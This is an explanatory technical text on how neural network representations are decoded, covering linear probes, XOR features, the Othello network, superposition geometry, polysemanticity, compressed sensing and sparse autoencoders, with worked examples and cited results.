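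Probes can generalise, although the result seems to imply that they should not. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on statements without "not". In these statements, truth and the XOR of truth and "not" carry the same information, and a probe will generally use both. When "not" appears, the XOR signal reverses. If both signals are equally strong, they cancel and the probe drops to chance, as in the $h=1$ row of the table. In practice, a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked fine on "Bob" statements, although transfer from statements without "not" to statements with it was less reliable.

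The likely explanation is that the XOR signals are weaker. In principal component analysis, which orders directions by how much the activity vectors vary along them, "not" appeared mainly in the first direction, the name in the third, and their XOR only from about the sixth onward. This corresponds to an $h$ below 1, where XOR can be decoded while the original variables still generalise. It does not explain why the XORs are weaker, and readers of the post disagreed about that.

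Some suggested that XORs arise as a side effect. If a model computes the name in a slightly but systematically different way when "not" is present, a probe can use that difference to find the XOR. This could happen if both variables need the same limited set of attention heads, the parts of a language model that copy information between words. Others thought the model might compute many combinations early because a few of them will be useful later. Each explanation could be true of some combinations.

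Other attempts to find XORs had mixed results. One reader tested a different model by combining the two names with the sentiment of product reviews. Probes for the name and the sentiment were more than 90% accurate, but those for the XOR reached only 75%. A linear probe can reach 75% without any XOR signal by getting three of the four combinations right, so the proper baseline for XOR is 75% rather than 50%. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, probes beat that baseline only in the last layer and at one checkpoint, after 16,000 training steps.

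The original test also had only 2,400 training statements, and each activity vector had 5,120 dimensions, so a linear probe could probably have fitted any labels on the training set. Testing on held-out statements guards against this, but some control probes scored well below 50% on those statements because the training and test sets came from the same small pool. If statements about India happen to be mostly true in the training set, they will be mostly false in the test set. A rerun with 10,000 inputs was meant to remove this problem.

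### Readable combinations in random networks

A probe can read a combination of variables even if the network never learned that combination. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of binary inputs linearly readable, provided that only a few inputs are active at once. If the inputs themselves are also linearly readable, then so is the XOR of each pair, as in the earlier example where a conjunctive unit for red squares joined the colour and shape units.

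The proof uses a simple readout from rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. To read the AND of inputs 1 and 2, the readout gives a positive weight to units whose random weights from these two inputs have the same sign, and a negative weight of the same size to the rest. If the random weights have a standard deviation of 1 and no other inputs are active, the average responses are as follows.

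| Active inputs | Units with weights of the same sign | Units with weights of opposite signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The difference is nonzero only if both inputs are active, so rescaling it gives their AND. Other active inputs add noise, which averages out over many units. With a fixed number of active inputs, the layer needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ units to keep the error below $\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. The total number of inputs affects the required number of units only through those factors, so a layer with far fewer units than pairs can make the AND of every pair readable.

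*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) examines what networks learn when they have to output all these ANDs. With 100 inputs, 3 of them active, and a layer of 1,000 units, training produced a circuit in which every unit contributed to every output. Changing only the readout weights turns AND into any other function of the two inputs, so the layer is no more specialised for AND than for XOR. With 10 or more active inputs and a narrow layer, training sometimes left the first layer at its random starting values and adjusted only the readout, so a successful probe on that layer would not be detecting anything it had learned.

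Whether randomness explains the XORs in LLaMA is less clear. After the experimenter shuffled the model's weights within each set of parameters, probes could still decode the name and "not", but they no longer beat the 75% baseline for the XOR. A reader who passed random inputs through ten random layers could decode XORs only when many units carried copies of the same input. These results suggest that training made the XORs in LLaMA easier to decode, whether or not the model uses them. They do not contradict the theorem, which assumes a wide layer with few active inputs.

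Hänni and colleagues also warn that linear separability alone may not be enough for a network to use a variable in further computation. If the margin between two groups is tiny, the next layer may be unable to compute even the AND of two separable variables. They therefore use a stricter definition, which requires the readout to stay within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1 for every input.

### An Othello-playing network

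A probe can also fail because the researcher has named the variable wrongly. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on a grid and flip each other's discs. The network never saw a board, but it learned to predict legal moves. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty got about a fifth of the squares wrong. Small nonlinear probes made far fewer errors, which suggested that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

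Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found in 2023 that linear probes worked very well when discs were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. "Mine" means a disc that belongs to the player about to move. These labels make sense for a network that predicts moves for both sides, because the same rules apply to each player in turn.

The "mine or yours" and "black or white" descriptions of a disc are related by an XOR with whose turn it is. Let $m$ be $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours", and let $t$ be $+1$ on Black's turn and $-1$ on White's. A disc is black when $mt=+1$. If the activity vector is a sum of separate effects of $m$ and $t$, it contains all the information about a disc's colour, but no linear probe can separate black from white across both players' turns. A probe for "black" trained only on Black's turns would work perfectly on those turns but be wrong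 on every one of White's.

The Othello result is the reverse of the LLaMA result, where a linear probe could decode both a variable and its XOR with another variable. If the Othello network had also made such XORs linearly decodable, both sets of labels would have passed the test, and linear probes alone would not have shown which set the network relies on. The probes actually failed with one set of labels, which helped to identify the other.

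Nanda and colleagues also changed the activity vector along the direction that separates "mine" from "yours" for a chosen square. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so later layers use this direction.

### Testing whether a network uses a decoded variable

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* ranks claims about features on a six-level scale, with claims that a successful probe can support near the bottom and claims that require evidence from an intervention near the top.

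In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) intervened on the computations behind probes in two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They approximated part of each model with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They traced which features contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the next token (a word or word fragment) the model produces. They then removed features that contribute to only one of these, or to both.

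The results for Gemma-2-2B show how far the two can come apart.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Changed tokens, toxicity | Truthfulness score | Changed tokens, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those behind the probe only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those behind the token only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those behind both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

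When Palit and colleagues removed the features that contributed only to the toxicity probe, the probe's score fell by more than half but no token changed. Much of what the probe detects therefore has no immediate effect on the output. This result is partly due to their selection of features, which excluded every feature that their tracing linked to the token.

The shared features are better evidence of what the model uses. Removing them lowered the toxicity score slightly more and changed the next token in 38% of cases. For truthfulness, removing them nearly eliminated the score and changed the next token in 67% of cases. The model may therefore use part of the information each probe decodes, although a shared feature could also affect the token for reasons unrelated to toxicity or truth. The test also covers only the next token, so it could miss information that matters later in the text.

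## Superposition: more features than dimensions

A layer of 1,000 units can have at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular feature directions. If it represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap.

### Adding up feature directions

Suppose a layer has $m$ units and represents $d$ features. The additive model of its activity vector $h$ is the linear representation defined earlier:

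$$h=\sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i\,w_i = Wf,$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its direction. The list $f$ contains all the values, and the columns of the matrix $W$ are the directions.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) tested the additive assumption in an image network. The activity vector for a picture of an elephant with a pink ball was close to the sum of the vectors for an elephant and for a pink ball. Photographs of a dog, a cat and both together gave a similar result. In ten further examples, the network's activity vectors were significantly more additive than a baseline, but the raw pixels were not.

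The simplest way to read feature $i$ is to multiply the activity vector by that feature's own direction:

$$w_i\cdot h=\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j .$$

If all directions have length 1, the first term is the value we want and the second is interference from the other features. Each of those features contributes its value times the cosine of the angle between its direction and that of feature $i$.

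*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours and two units. Red has the direction $(1,0)$, green $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an overlap of $-\tfrac12$.

| Active features | Activity vector | Red reading | Green reading | Blue reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
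| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Red and blue | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If feature values are never negative, a decoder can recover any single colour exactly, at any intensity, by replacing negative readings with zero. If red and blue are present at equal strength, it identifies both but halves their values. If all three colours are present at equal strength, the activity vector is the same as when no colour is present, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

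The code therefore depends on sparsity, with few features active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* describes the typical situation as having far fewer active features than units, far fewer units than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features. With 1,000 features and at most three active at a time, there are about 167 million possible patterns.

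Researchers define superposition differently. Klindt and colleagues explain that Smolensky used the word in 1990 just for adding vectors together, whatever the angles between them. The definition used here, from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026), requires that every feature's direction overlap with at least one other, and that a single decoder recover all the features with an $R^2$ close to 1. Neurons A and B from the earlier table meet this definition because their colour and shape directions are about 63 degrees apart, even though they represent only two variables with two units. The more interesting case is $d>m$, where there are more features than dimensions.

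### The least possible overlap

For $d$ directions of length 1 in $m<d$ dimensions, the squared overlaps satisfy

$$\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2\;\ge\;\frac{d(d-m)}{m},$$

counting each pair twice. The proof uses the matrix $W^\top W$, which contains the overlap of every direction with every other and has ones on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues add up to $d$, and at most $m$ of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is therefore smallest when $m$ of them equal $d/m$, which gives $d^2/m$. This sum equals the sum of all squared entries of the matrix, so subtracting the $d$ ones on the diagonal leaves $d(d-m)/m$.

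Five directions in a plane must therefore have a total squared overlap of at least $5\times3/2=7.5$. In a regular pentagon, each direction is at 72 degrees to two of the others and at 144 degrees to the other two. The squared cosines of these angles are 0.095 and 0.655, so each direction contributes $2(0.095+0.655)=1.5$. The total for all five is 7.5, which is the minimum.

Overlaps can be much smaller in high dimensions. For 1,000 directions in 100 dimensions, the bound is 9,000, spread over 999,000 ordered pairs. The typical overlap can then be as small as 0.095, or an angle of about 85 degrees. If ten other features are active with a value of 1 and their overlaps have random signs, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.3. With 100 other active features, it is about 0.95, nearly as large as the signal.

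The bound ignores the signs of the overlaps, which can matter a great deal. Four features in a plane must have a total squared overlap of at least 4. One code reaches this minimum with two perpendicular pairs of features, where the features in each pair point in opposite directions. The sign of the response then distinguishes the two features in a pair, as long as they are not active together. Another code also reaches the minimum but gives both features in each pair the same direction, so they cannot be distinguished.

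### The toy networks of 2022

Researchers had speculated about superposition for some time before Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in small trained networks. Each feature in their artificial data was zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed $d$ features into $m$ hidden units and then tried to reconstruct them:

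$$h=Wf,\qquad \hat f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

Training adjusted $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise the average of $\sum_i I_i(f_i-\hat f_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. To estimate each feature, the network reads along that feature's own direction, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero.

With five features and two hidden units, how the network represented the features depended on their sparsity. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented the four most important features as two pairs of opposite directions and still dropped the fifth. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

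Without the ReLU, the network never represented more features than it had hidden units. Adding a feature lets the network reconstruct it, but its overlaps with other features add errors to their reconstructions. In a linear network, these errors are always at least as large as the improvement. The ReLU removes some of them. When only one feature is active, a negative overlap produces a negative reading, which the ReLU sets to zero. A negative offset can also remove small positive readings, although it weakens the readings of active features too.

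A small example, adapted from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, shows when two features should share a dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the network has one hidden unit. If the features have opposite directions, so that $h=f_1-f_2$, the ReLU output is wrong only when both are active, because they cancel and the network misses both. The expected squared error is therefore $2p^2$. Alternatively, the network can represent feature 1 perfectly and always output the average value $p$ for feature 2, with an expected error of $p(1-p)$. At $p=0.05$, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.0475 without it. Sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one third.

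If feature 2 has an importance of $I$ and feature 1 an importance of 1, the error is $(1+I)p^2$ with sharing and $Ip(1-p)$ without it. Sharing then gives the lower error only when $p<I/(1+2I)$, which is about 0.08 for $I=0.1$. An important feature should therefore share its dimension with a minor one only if both are rare. Elhage and colleagues saw this pattern in larger toy networks, where superposition started among the less important features and reached the most important ones last.

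The network changed abruptly between dropping a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it its own dimension, because it switches when the error of one arrangement falls below that of another. Tom McGrath found a further arrangement even with two features and one unit. Without offsets, two important features that are often active can both get a weight near $1/\sqrt2$, and the network then outputs their average for both.

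### Feature capacity and the shapes

The fraction of a dimension that a feature occupies is its capacity:

$$C_i=\frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2},$$

where the sum includes $j=i$. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. In the pentagon, the feature's overlap with itself contributes 1 to the sum and its overlaps with the others contribute 1.5, so $C_i=1/2.5=0.4$. The five features together use $5\times0.4=2$ dimensions, which is all there are. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, prove that the total can never exceed the number of dimensions.

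Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units. The features' capacities, which they call dimensionality, clustered around a few fractions that correspond to regular shapes.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |

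A network often combined several of these shapes in perpendicular subspaces, so features in different shapes did not interfere. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle in a plane and an opposite pair at right angles to it, which uses $3\times\tfrac23+2\times\tfrac12=3$ dimensions. The shapes also depended on how often each feature was active. When one feature in a pentagon became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed to two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

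Capacity, like the overlap bound, ignores signs. Two features with the same direction have a capacity of one half each, and so do two features with opposite directions, although nothing can separate the two that share a direction. Capacity therefore measures how much room a feature takes up, not how accurately a decoder can recover it.

Elhage and colleagues thought the tidy shapes were probably at least partly peculiar to their toy networks, and later work supports this. Scherlis and colleagues studied networks that compute a weighted sum of squared features with too few units. The best solution puts the features that share dimensions into one large group rather than small regular shapes. But it still gives the most important features a full dimension each and leaves out the least important ones.

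In that model, whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis $k$, the average fourth power of a feature divided by the square of its average square. Sharing is optimal only if $k$ exceeds 3, the value for a bell curve. A feature that is $+1$ or $-1$ with total probability $p$, and 0 otherwise, has $k=1/p$, so sharing is optimal only if the feature is active less than a third of the time. If $\lambda$ is the importance above which a feature gets its own dimension, features share dimensions when their importance lies between $2\lambda/(k-1)$ and $\lambda$. For $p=0.05$, features with importance as low as about a tenth of $\lambda$ still get some capacity.

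Most of these results assume independent features. When Elhage and colleagues made features occur together, the networks tended to represent them in perpendicular directions, or in neighbouring ones if there were too few dimensions. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions.

Prieto and colleagues trained a similar network on data recording which of 10,000 common words occur in each of many Wikipedia passages. Interference was sometimes useful. For example, "December" and "Christmas" often occur in the same passage, so a positive overlap between their directions lets one word help reconstruct the other. Related words formed clusters in a network with 200 hidden units. The clusters were weaker with 800 units, but reappeared when training penalised large weights. This makes sense because giving each of $d$ features a direction of length 1 requires a total squared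 weight of $d$, while using $m$ dimensions to capture what the features have in common requires only $m$.

### Units that respond to several features despite spare room

If a layer represents more features than it has units, at least one unit must respond to more than one feature. The forum post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that a unit can also respond to several features when the layer has no more features than units, though many researchers treat superposition and polysemanticity as the same.

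One alternative is a rotated code, which can make every unit look mixed. For example, rotating the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ by 45 degrees gives $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(-0.71,0.71)$. The new directions are still perpendicular, so each feature keeps a capacity of 1 and neither interferes with the other.

Whether we should expect such rotations depends on the layer. If the next step is linear, its weights can undo any rotation, so nothing favours the unit axes over other directions. A nonlinear function such as a ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes the unit axes special. Elhage and colleagues call these axes a privileged basis. Features are more likely to line up with units when there is a privileged basis, but this is not guaranteed.

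Units can also come to respond to several features by accident. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) traces this to the random initial weights. In the experiments described in *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, each input contained a single feature, and training penalised activity in the hidden layer. Under this penalty, each feature came to rely on one unit, usually the one that happened to respond to it most strongly at the start.

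Two features have the same strongest unit with probability $1/m$. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them loses the unit. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output tells them apart, so training has no reason to separate them. Half of the collisions are of this harmless kind, and with $d(d-1)/2$ pairs of features we should expect about

$$\frac{d^2}{4m}$$

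shared units. For 256 features, this is 64 shared units in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. The trained networks followed this formula quite closely.

An accidental pair has the same geometry as an opposite pair in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, so it counts as superposition if the definition requires only overlap and recoverability. But the layer with the accidental pair has unused units. To show that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, one has to count the features that a decoder can recover and compare the total with $m$.

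The remedy for polysemanticity also depends on its cause. A layer of 1,000 units can represent 1,000 features without superposition, but by the formula, reducing the expected number of accidental pairs to one would take about 250,000 units. Changing the training may be easier. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests duplicating a shared unit, adding a little noise to the copies and training further, in the hope that each copy keeps one feature.

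The result may depend heavily on the assumption that no two features are ever active together. One reader predicted that many, perhaps all, of the shared units would disappear if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters but considered it fairly realistic, because most unrelated features rarely occur together.

Like *Incidental polysemanticity*, *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes trained networks in which features shared units even though there were fewer features than units. It suggests that training finds such solutions because there are many more ways to arrange overlapping codes than separate ones.

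Other units only appear to respond to unrelated things. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs with different meanings may contain the same word. A unit that responds to both river banks and savings banks may simply detect the word "bank".

### Superposition and nonlinear mixed selectivity

Some papers, such as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), treat "mixed selectivity" as the neuroscience term for polysemanticity. The comparison holds for single units, but superposition and nonlinear mixing have nearly opposite effects on the code as a whole.

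| | Superposition | Nonlinear mixed selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| What is mixed | Directions of separate features, by addition | Values of several variables, through interactions within a unit |
| Are features sparse? | Usually: few of many are active at once | Not necessarily: in a typical experiment, every variable has a value on every trial |
| Compression or expansion | Compresses many features into fewer dimensions | Expands a few variables into more dimensions |
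| Effect on a linear readout | Usually loses accuracy through interference | Can separate more dichotomies, including XOR |
| What a single unit looks like | Responds to several features, with separate effects that add up before any threshold | The effect of one variable depends on the value of another |

The pentagon compresses five features into two dimensions, while a conjunctive unit for red squares expands two binary variables into three dimensions. Klindt and colleagues note that if a network simply adds the vectors for blue, triangle, red and square, a blue triangle with a red square gives the same total as a red triangle with a blue square. Expanding the representation with units that each respond to one combination of colour and shape would distinguish the two scenes.

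Superposition followed by a threshold can nevertheless produce interactions. In the three-colour code, the first unit receives $f_{\text{red}}-\tfrac12 f_{\text{green}}-\tfrac12 f_{\text{blue}}$. If the unit applies a ReLU, it responds with 1 to red alone, 0.5 to red and green together, and 0 to green alone. Green therefore lowers the response only when red is present, which counts as nonlinear mixed selectivity by the usual test.

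Recordings of mixed neurons are therefore weak evidence that the brain uses superposition. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) cites mixed selectivity as a reason to assume superposition in both brains and artificial networks, but leaves open whether a sparse additive model describes real neural activity well. It also notes that some visual neurons, such as those selective for faces, have similar tuning across individuals and species, which suggests that some prominent features have dedicated neurons.

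Suppose a unit responds with 0.7 to feature A alone and 0.7 to feature B alone. It could be one of two units that together represent A and B in perpendicular directions, rotated from the units' axes. If the two units also represent features C and D, in the directions opposite to A and B, the code has four features in two dimensions, but the responses to A and B are the same. A nonlinear unit could also give these responses, and would respond differently only when A and B occur together, which may almost never happen if the features are sparse. Even an interaction between A and B could come from a threshold applied to superposed features. Telling these codes apart requires knowing the directions of the other features, which are usually unknown in a trained network.

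## Reading superposed features with linear and nonlinear decoders

In a layer that adds up feature directions, every feature is linearly represented. A feature is also linearly accessible if a weighted sum of the layer's activity can read it out without too much interference from the other directions. A nonlinear decoder can remove some of that interference.

### Two features on one axis

The earlier one-unit code, $h=f_1-f_2$, represents two independent features, each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* compares two ways of reading it.

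The best weighted sum for feature 1 is $\hat f_1=p+h/2$. If both features are rare, this gives about 0.5 when feature 1 is active, −0.5 when feature 2 is active and 0 when neither is. A larger weight on $h$ would bring the 0.5 closer to 1 but push the −0.5 further below 0. The $R^2$ is exactly 1/2 for either feature, no matter how rare the features are.

The ReLU decoder, $\hat f_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$, fails only when both features are active, with probability $p^2$, so

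$$R^2=1-\frac{p^2}{p(1-p)}=1-\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is 0.89 for $p=0.1$ and 0.99 for $p=0.01$. For $p$ above one third, the ReLU decoder does worse than the weighted sum.

The limit of 1/2 applies to a decoder that must output the feature's value. A linear classifier that only detects whether feature 1 is active can threshold $h$ at 0.5 and make the same errors as the ReLU decoder. A low $R^2$ from a linear regression is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

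The same limit applies to larger codes. If $d$ independent features with equal variance share $m$ dimensions, the average $R^2$ of the best linear decoder is at most $m/d$, however sparse the features are, because its readings can vary in only $m$ independent ways. The limit is 2/3 for three colours in a plane and 0.1 for 1,000 features in 100 dimensions.

### Recovering sparse features by optimisation

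In the earlier code for red, green and blue, with directions 120 degrees apart, the ReLU decoder halves the values of two equally strong colours. A decoder can recover both exactly if it finds the non-negative values that reproduce the activity and have the smallest total. For example, red and blue at strength 1 give the activity vector $(0.5,-0.87)$. Adding the same amount $t$ to all three colours leaves this vector unchanged, so the possible values of red, green and blue are $(1+t,\,t,\,1+t)$. Green cannot be negative, so the total is smallest at $t=0$, which gives the correct values.

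This rule works for any one or two colours at any strengths, but it fails when all three are present. For example, it decodes strengths of 3, 1 and 2 as 2, 0 and 1. It decodes three equal strengths as zero, because no decoder can distinguish them from no colour.

Compressed sensing, a field of signal processing, extends this idea to large codes. Given the matrix $W$ of feature directions, the decoder looks for the feature values with the smallest $\sum_i|f_i|$ that satisfy $Wf=h$. Minimising the number of active features would be more direct, but is computationally intractable in general. Practical algorithms such as FISTA allow some mismatch and minimise

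$$\tfrac12\lVert h-Wf\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i|f_i| .$$

FISTA starts with all feature values at zero. At each step it computes the part of the activity vector that the current values do not reconstruct, adjusts the values of features whose directions match that part, and shrinks all values slightly towards zero. Once the red feature accounts for part of the vector, that part no longer raises the values of overlapping features. A fixed weighted sum cannot make this correction because its weights are the same for every input.

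The answer is unique only if two different lists of at most $k$ active features never produce the same activity vector. Two such lists differ in at most $2k$ entries, so *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the condition that the smallest linearly dependent set of directions must have more than $2k$ members. The three colours satisfy this only for $k=1$, because their directions add up to zero. If negative values were possible, red and green at strength 1 would produce the same activity vector as blue at −1.

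Noise requires a stronger condition, called the restricted isometry property, under which $W$ roughly preserves the lengths of all these sparse differences. Suitable random directions have this property with high probability when the number of dimensions is on the order of $k\log(d/k)$.

### How many dimensions each decoder needs

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a single linear map needs to read every feature. They let feature values lie between −1 and 1 and require every reading to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, for every possible set of $k$ active features. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the required number of dimensions is at most of the order of $k^2\log d$ and at least of the order of

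$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac dk .$$

The number of dimensions a linear decoder needs therefore grows nearly with the square of the number of active features, $k$, while the number needed for sparse optimisation grows roughly in proportion to $k$. Both grow only logarithmically with the total number of features, so for fixed $k$ a linear map can read exponentially many features from a layer.

The upper bound comes from choosing directions at random. If no two directions overlap by more than $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features can disturb a reading by at most $\varepsilon$. Random directions meet this condition once $m$ is of the order of $k^2\log d/\varepsilon^2$.

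The lower bound is harder to prove because a probe need not point in the same direction as its feature. Garg and colleagues construct codes in which all feature directions are nearly parallel, yet linear probes still read every feature. Counting how many nearly perpendicular directions fit into a space would therefore not be enough to prove the bound.

The proof uses the matrix whose entry $M_{ij}$ is the reading of probe $i$ when only feature $j$ is active, at strength 1. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the rank of the matrix is at most $m$. A theorem Alon published in 2003 implies that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and very small entries elsewhere has a high rank. So if $m$ is too small, any group of about $d/(4k)$ features must include two that interfere by more than $\varepsilon/k$.

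Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, then shows that such pairs are so common that at least one probe picks up this much interference from $2k$ different features. At least $k$ of these features push the reading in the same direction, so the total error exceeds $\varepsilon$ when exactly those $k$ are active.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, evaluate these formulas for a million features, 100 of them active, with all unknown constants set to one. Sparse optimisation then needs about 920 dimensions and a linear map about 20,000. A typical language model layer, with 4,096 dimensions, lies between the two.

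The comparison illustrates the difference in growth but does not show that linear decoding fails in a layer of that size, because the constants could be far from one. Garg and colleagues' lower bound on reading feature values also formally requires $\varepsilon$ to exceed 2.2 for these values of $d$ and $k$, which is useless when the feature values lie between −1 and 1.

### Worst cases and typical inputs

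The factor of $k^2$ comes from the worst case, in which all $k$ active features shift a reading the same way. Overlaps between random directions have a typical size of $1/\sqrt m$, so $k$ of them can add up to $k/\sqrt m$. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is only $\sqrt{k/m}$. To keep this total below a fixed error, the number of dimensions $m$ must grow in proportion to $k$.

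Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turns this argument into a guarantee. For random directions, any one set of $k$ active features and no noise, all readings are within $\varepsilon$ of the true values with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$m\ge\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}.$$

With a million features, 100 active, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 15,000 dimensions. Garg and colleagues' random construction, which must work for every set of active features, needs more than two million by their formula. That is more than the number of features, so giving each feature its own dimension would take fewer dimensions.

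A linear decoder can therefore work on most inputs in a layer that is much too small for the worst-case guarantee. It still makes errors, and halving the allowed error takes four times as many dimensions. Sparse optimisation recovers the exact values if there is no noise and its conditions hold.

Garg and colleagues also prove that adding an offset and an increasing activation function to a linear probe barely reduces the number of dimensions needed. If the function's output is always higher when a feature is active than when it is inactive, the weighted sum inside the function must be higher too, so a linear probe with a threshold could already detect the feature.

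This is compatible with the earlier result for the code with two features on one axis, where a ReLU raised the $R^2$ from 1/2 to nearly 1. Garg and colleagues require a correct answer for every allowed combination, while $R^2$ is an average over inputs. The two features cancel when both are active, so if that combination is allowed, the code fails their test with any decoder, however rare the combination is. But it occurs with probability $p^2$, so it hardly affects $R^2$ when $p$ is small.

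The two results also measure error differently. A feature that is active on one input in 10,000 has a variance of about 0.0001. If its reading is off by 0.1 on every input, the mean squared error is 0.01, or 100 times the variance, and $R^2$ is about −99. A threshold at 0.5 still classifies every input correctly. An activation function can therefore improve $R^2$ greatly without making more features detectable.

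### Sparse autoencoders as decoders

All these decoders require the feature directions, which are usually unknown in a trained network. A sparse autoencoder learns directions from a large collection of activity vectors. Its encoder computes

$$\hat f=\sigma(Vh+c),$$

where $V$ and $c$ are learned weights and offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU that leaves only a few outputs above zero. Its decoder adds up the learned directions to reconstruct the activity vector, as $\hat h=\hat W\hat f+b$. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping $\hat f$ sparse. The entries of $\hat f$ are called latents, and the hope is that each one corresponds to a feature of the network.

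A sparse autoencoder's decoder assumes that features are represented linearly, and its encoder computes each latent with one weighted sum and one activation function. Vompa points out that standard sparse autoencoders therefore face much the same limits as linear probes. The encoder has to learn one set of weights that works for all inputs, whereas FISTA solves a new optimisation problem for each input.

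Vompa tested encoders that refine their first estimate over several steps. On activity from CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, 16 refinement steps raised the explained variance of the reconstruction from 0.70 to 0.76. On the language model Qwen3-4B, explained variance was 0.999 with or without refinement, but replacing the model's activity with the reconstruction damaged its predictions slightly more after 16 steps than after none.

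Matching pursuit, which finds one feature at a time and subtracts it before looking for the next, caused less than half as much damage as the standard encoder. Vompa attributes this to a few features in the language model being much stronger than the rest, so that removing them first makes the weaker ones easier to find. This difference was not visible in the reconstruction scores, which were almost identical.

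### New combinations of familiar features

A linear probe can learn to cancel the interference in its training data and then fail when the same features appear in new combinations. The three colours give a simple example. Suppose the training inputs contain either red and green or green and blue, with strengths drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the probe must say whether red exceeds 0.5. The weighted sum

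$$h_1+\frac{h_2}{\sqrt3}$$

equals the strength of red whenever red appears with green, and is never positive when green appears with blue. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe is therefore perfect on the training data. But when red appears with blue, the same sum equals red *minus* blue. The probe then misses three quarters of the inputs in which red exceeds 0.5.

More training would not fix this probe, even with all three pairs included. Across all three, the strength of red is $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+|h_2|/\sqrt3)$, and the absolute value bends the boundary in a way no linear probe can reproduce. Sparse optimisation recovers red from every pair, including pairs absent from the training data.

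Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran this kind of test on artificial data with 50 to 10,000 features. On each input, a few features had random values between 0 and 1, and a random matrix compressed them into fewer dimensions. Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data. The task was again to say whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5.

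When FISTA was given the true directions, accuracy on the new combinations was about 97% at every size. The recovered feature values correlated with the true ones at 0.95 or higher on familiar combinations and 0.83 or higher on new ones. The information was therefore present, and a decoder that knew the directions could use it.

When FISTA also had to learn the directions, by alternating between estimating the feature values and updating the dictionary, it reached about 92% accuracy on new combinations with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activity vectors. With 10,000 features, the correlation between its estimates and the true feature values fell to about 0.3, and it did worse than the probe. Sparse autoencoders offered no consistent advantage over the probe at any size.

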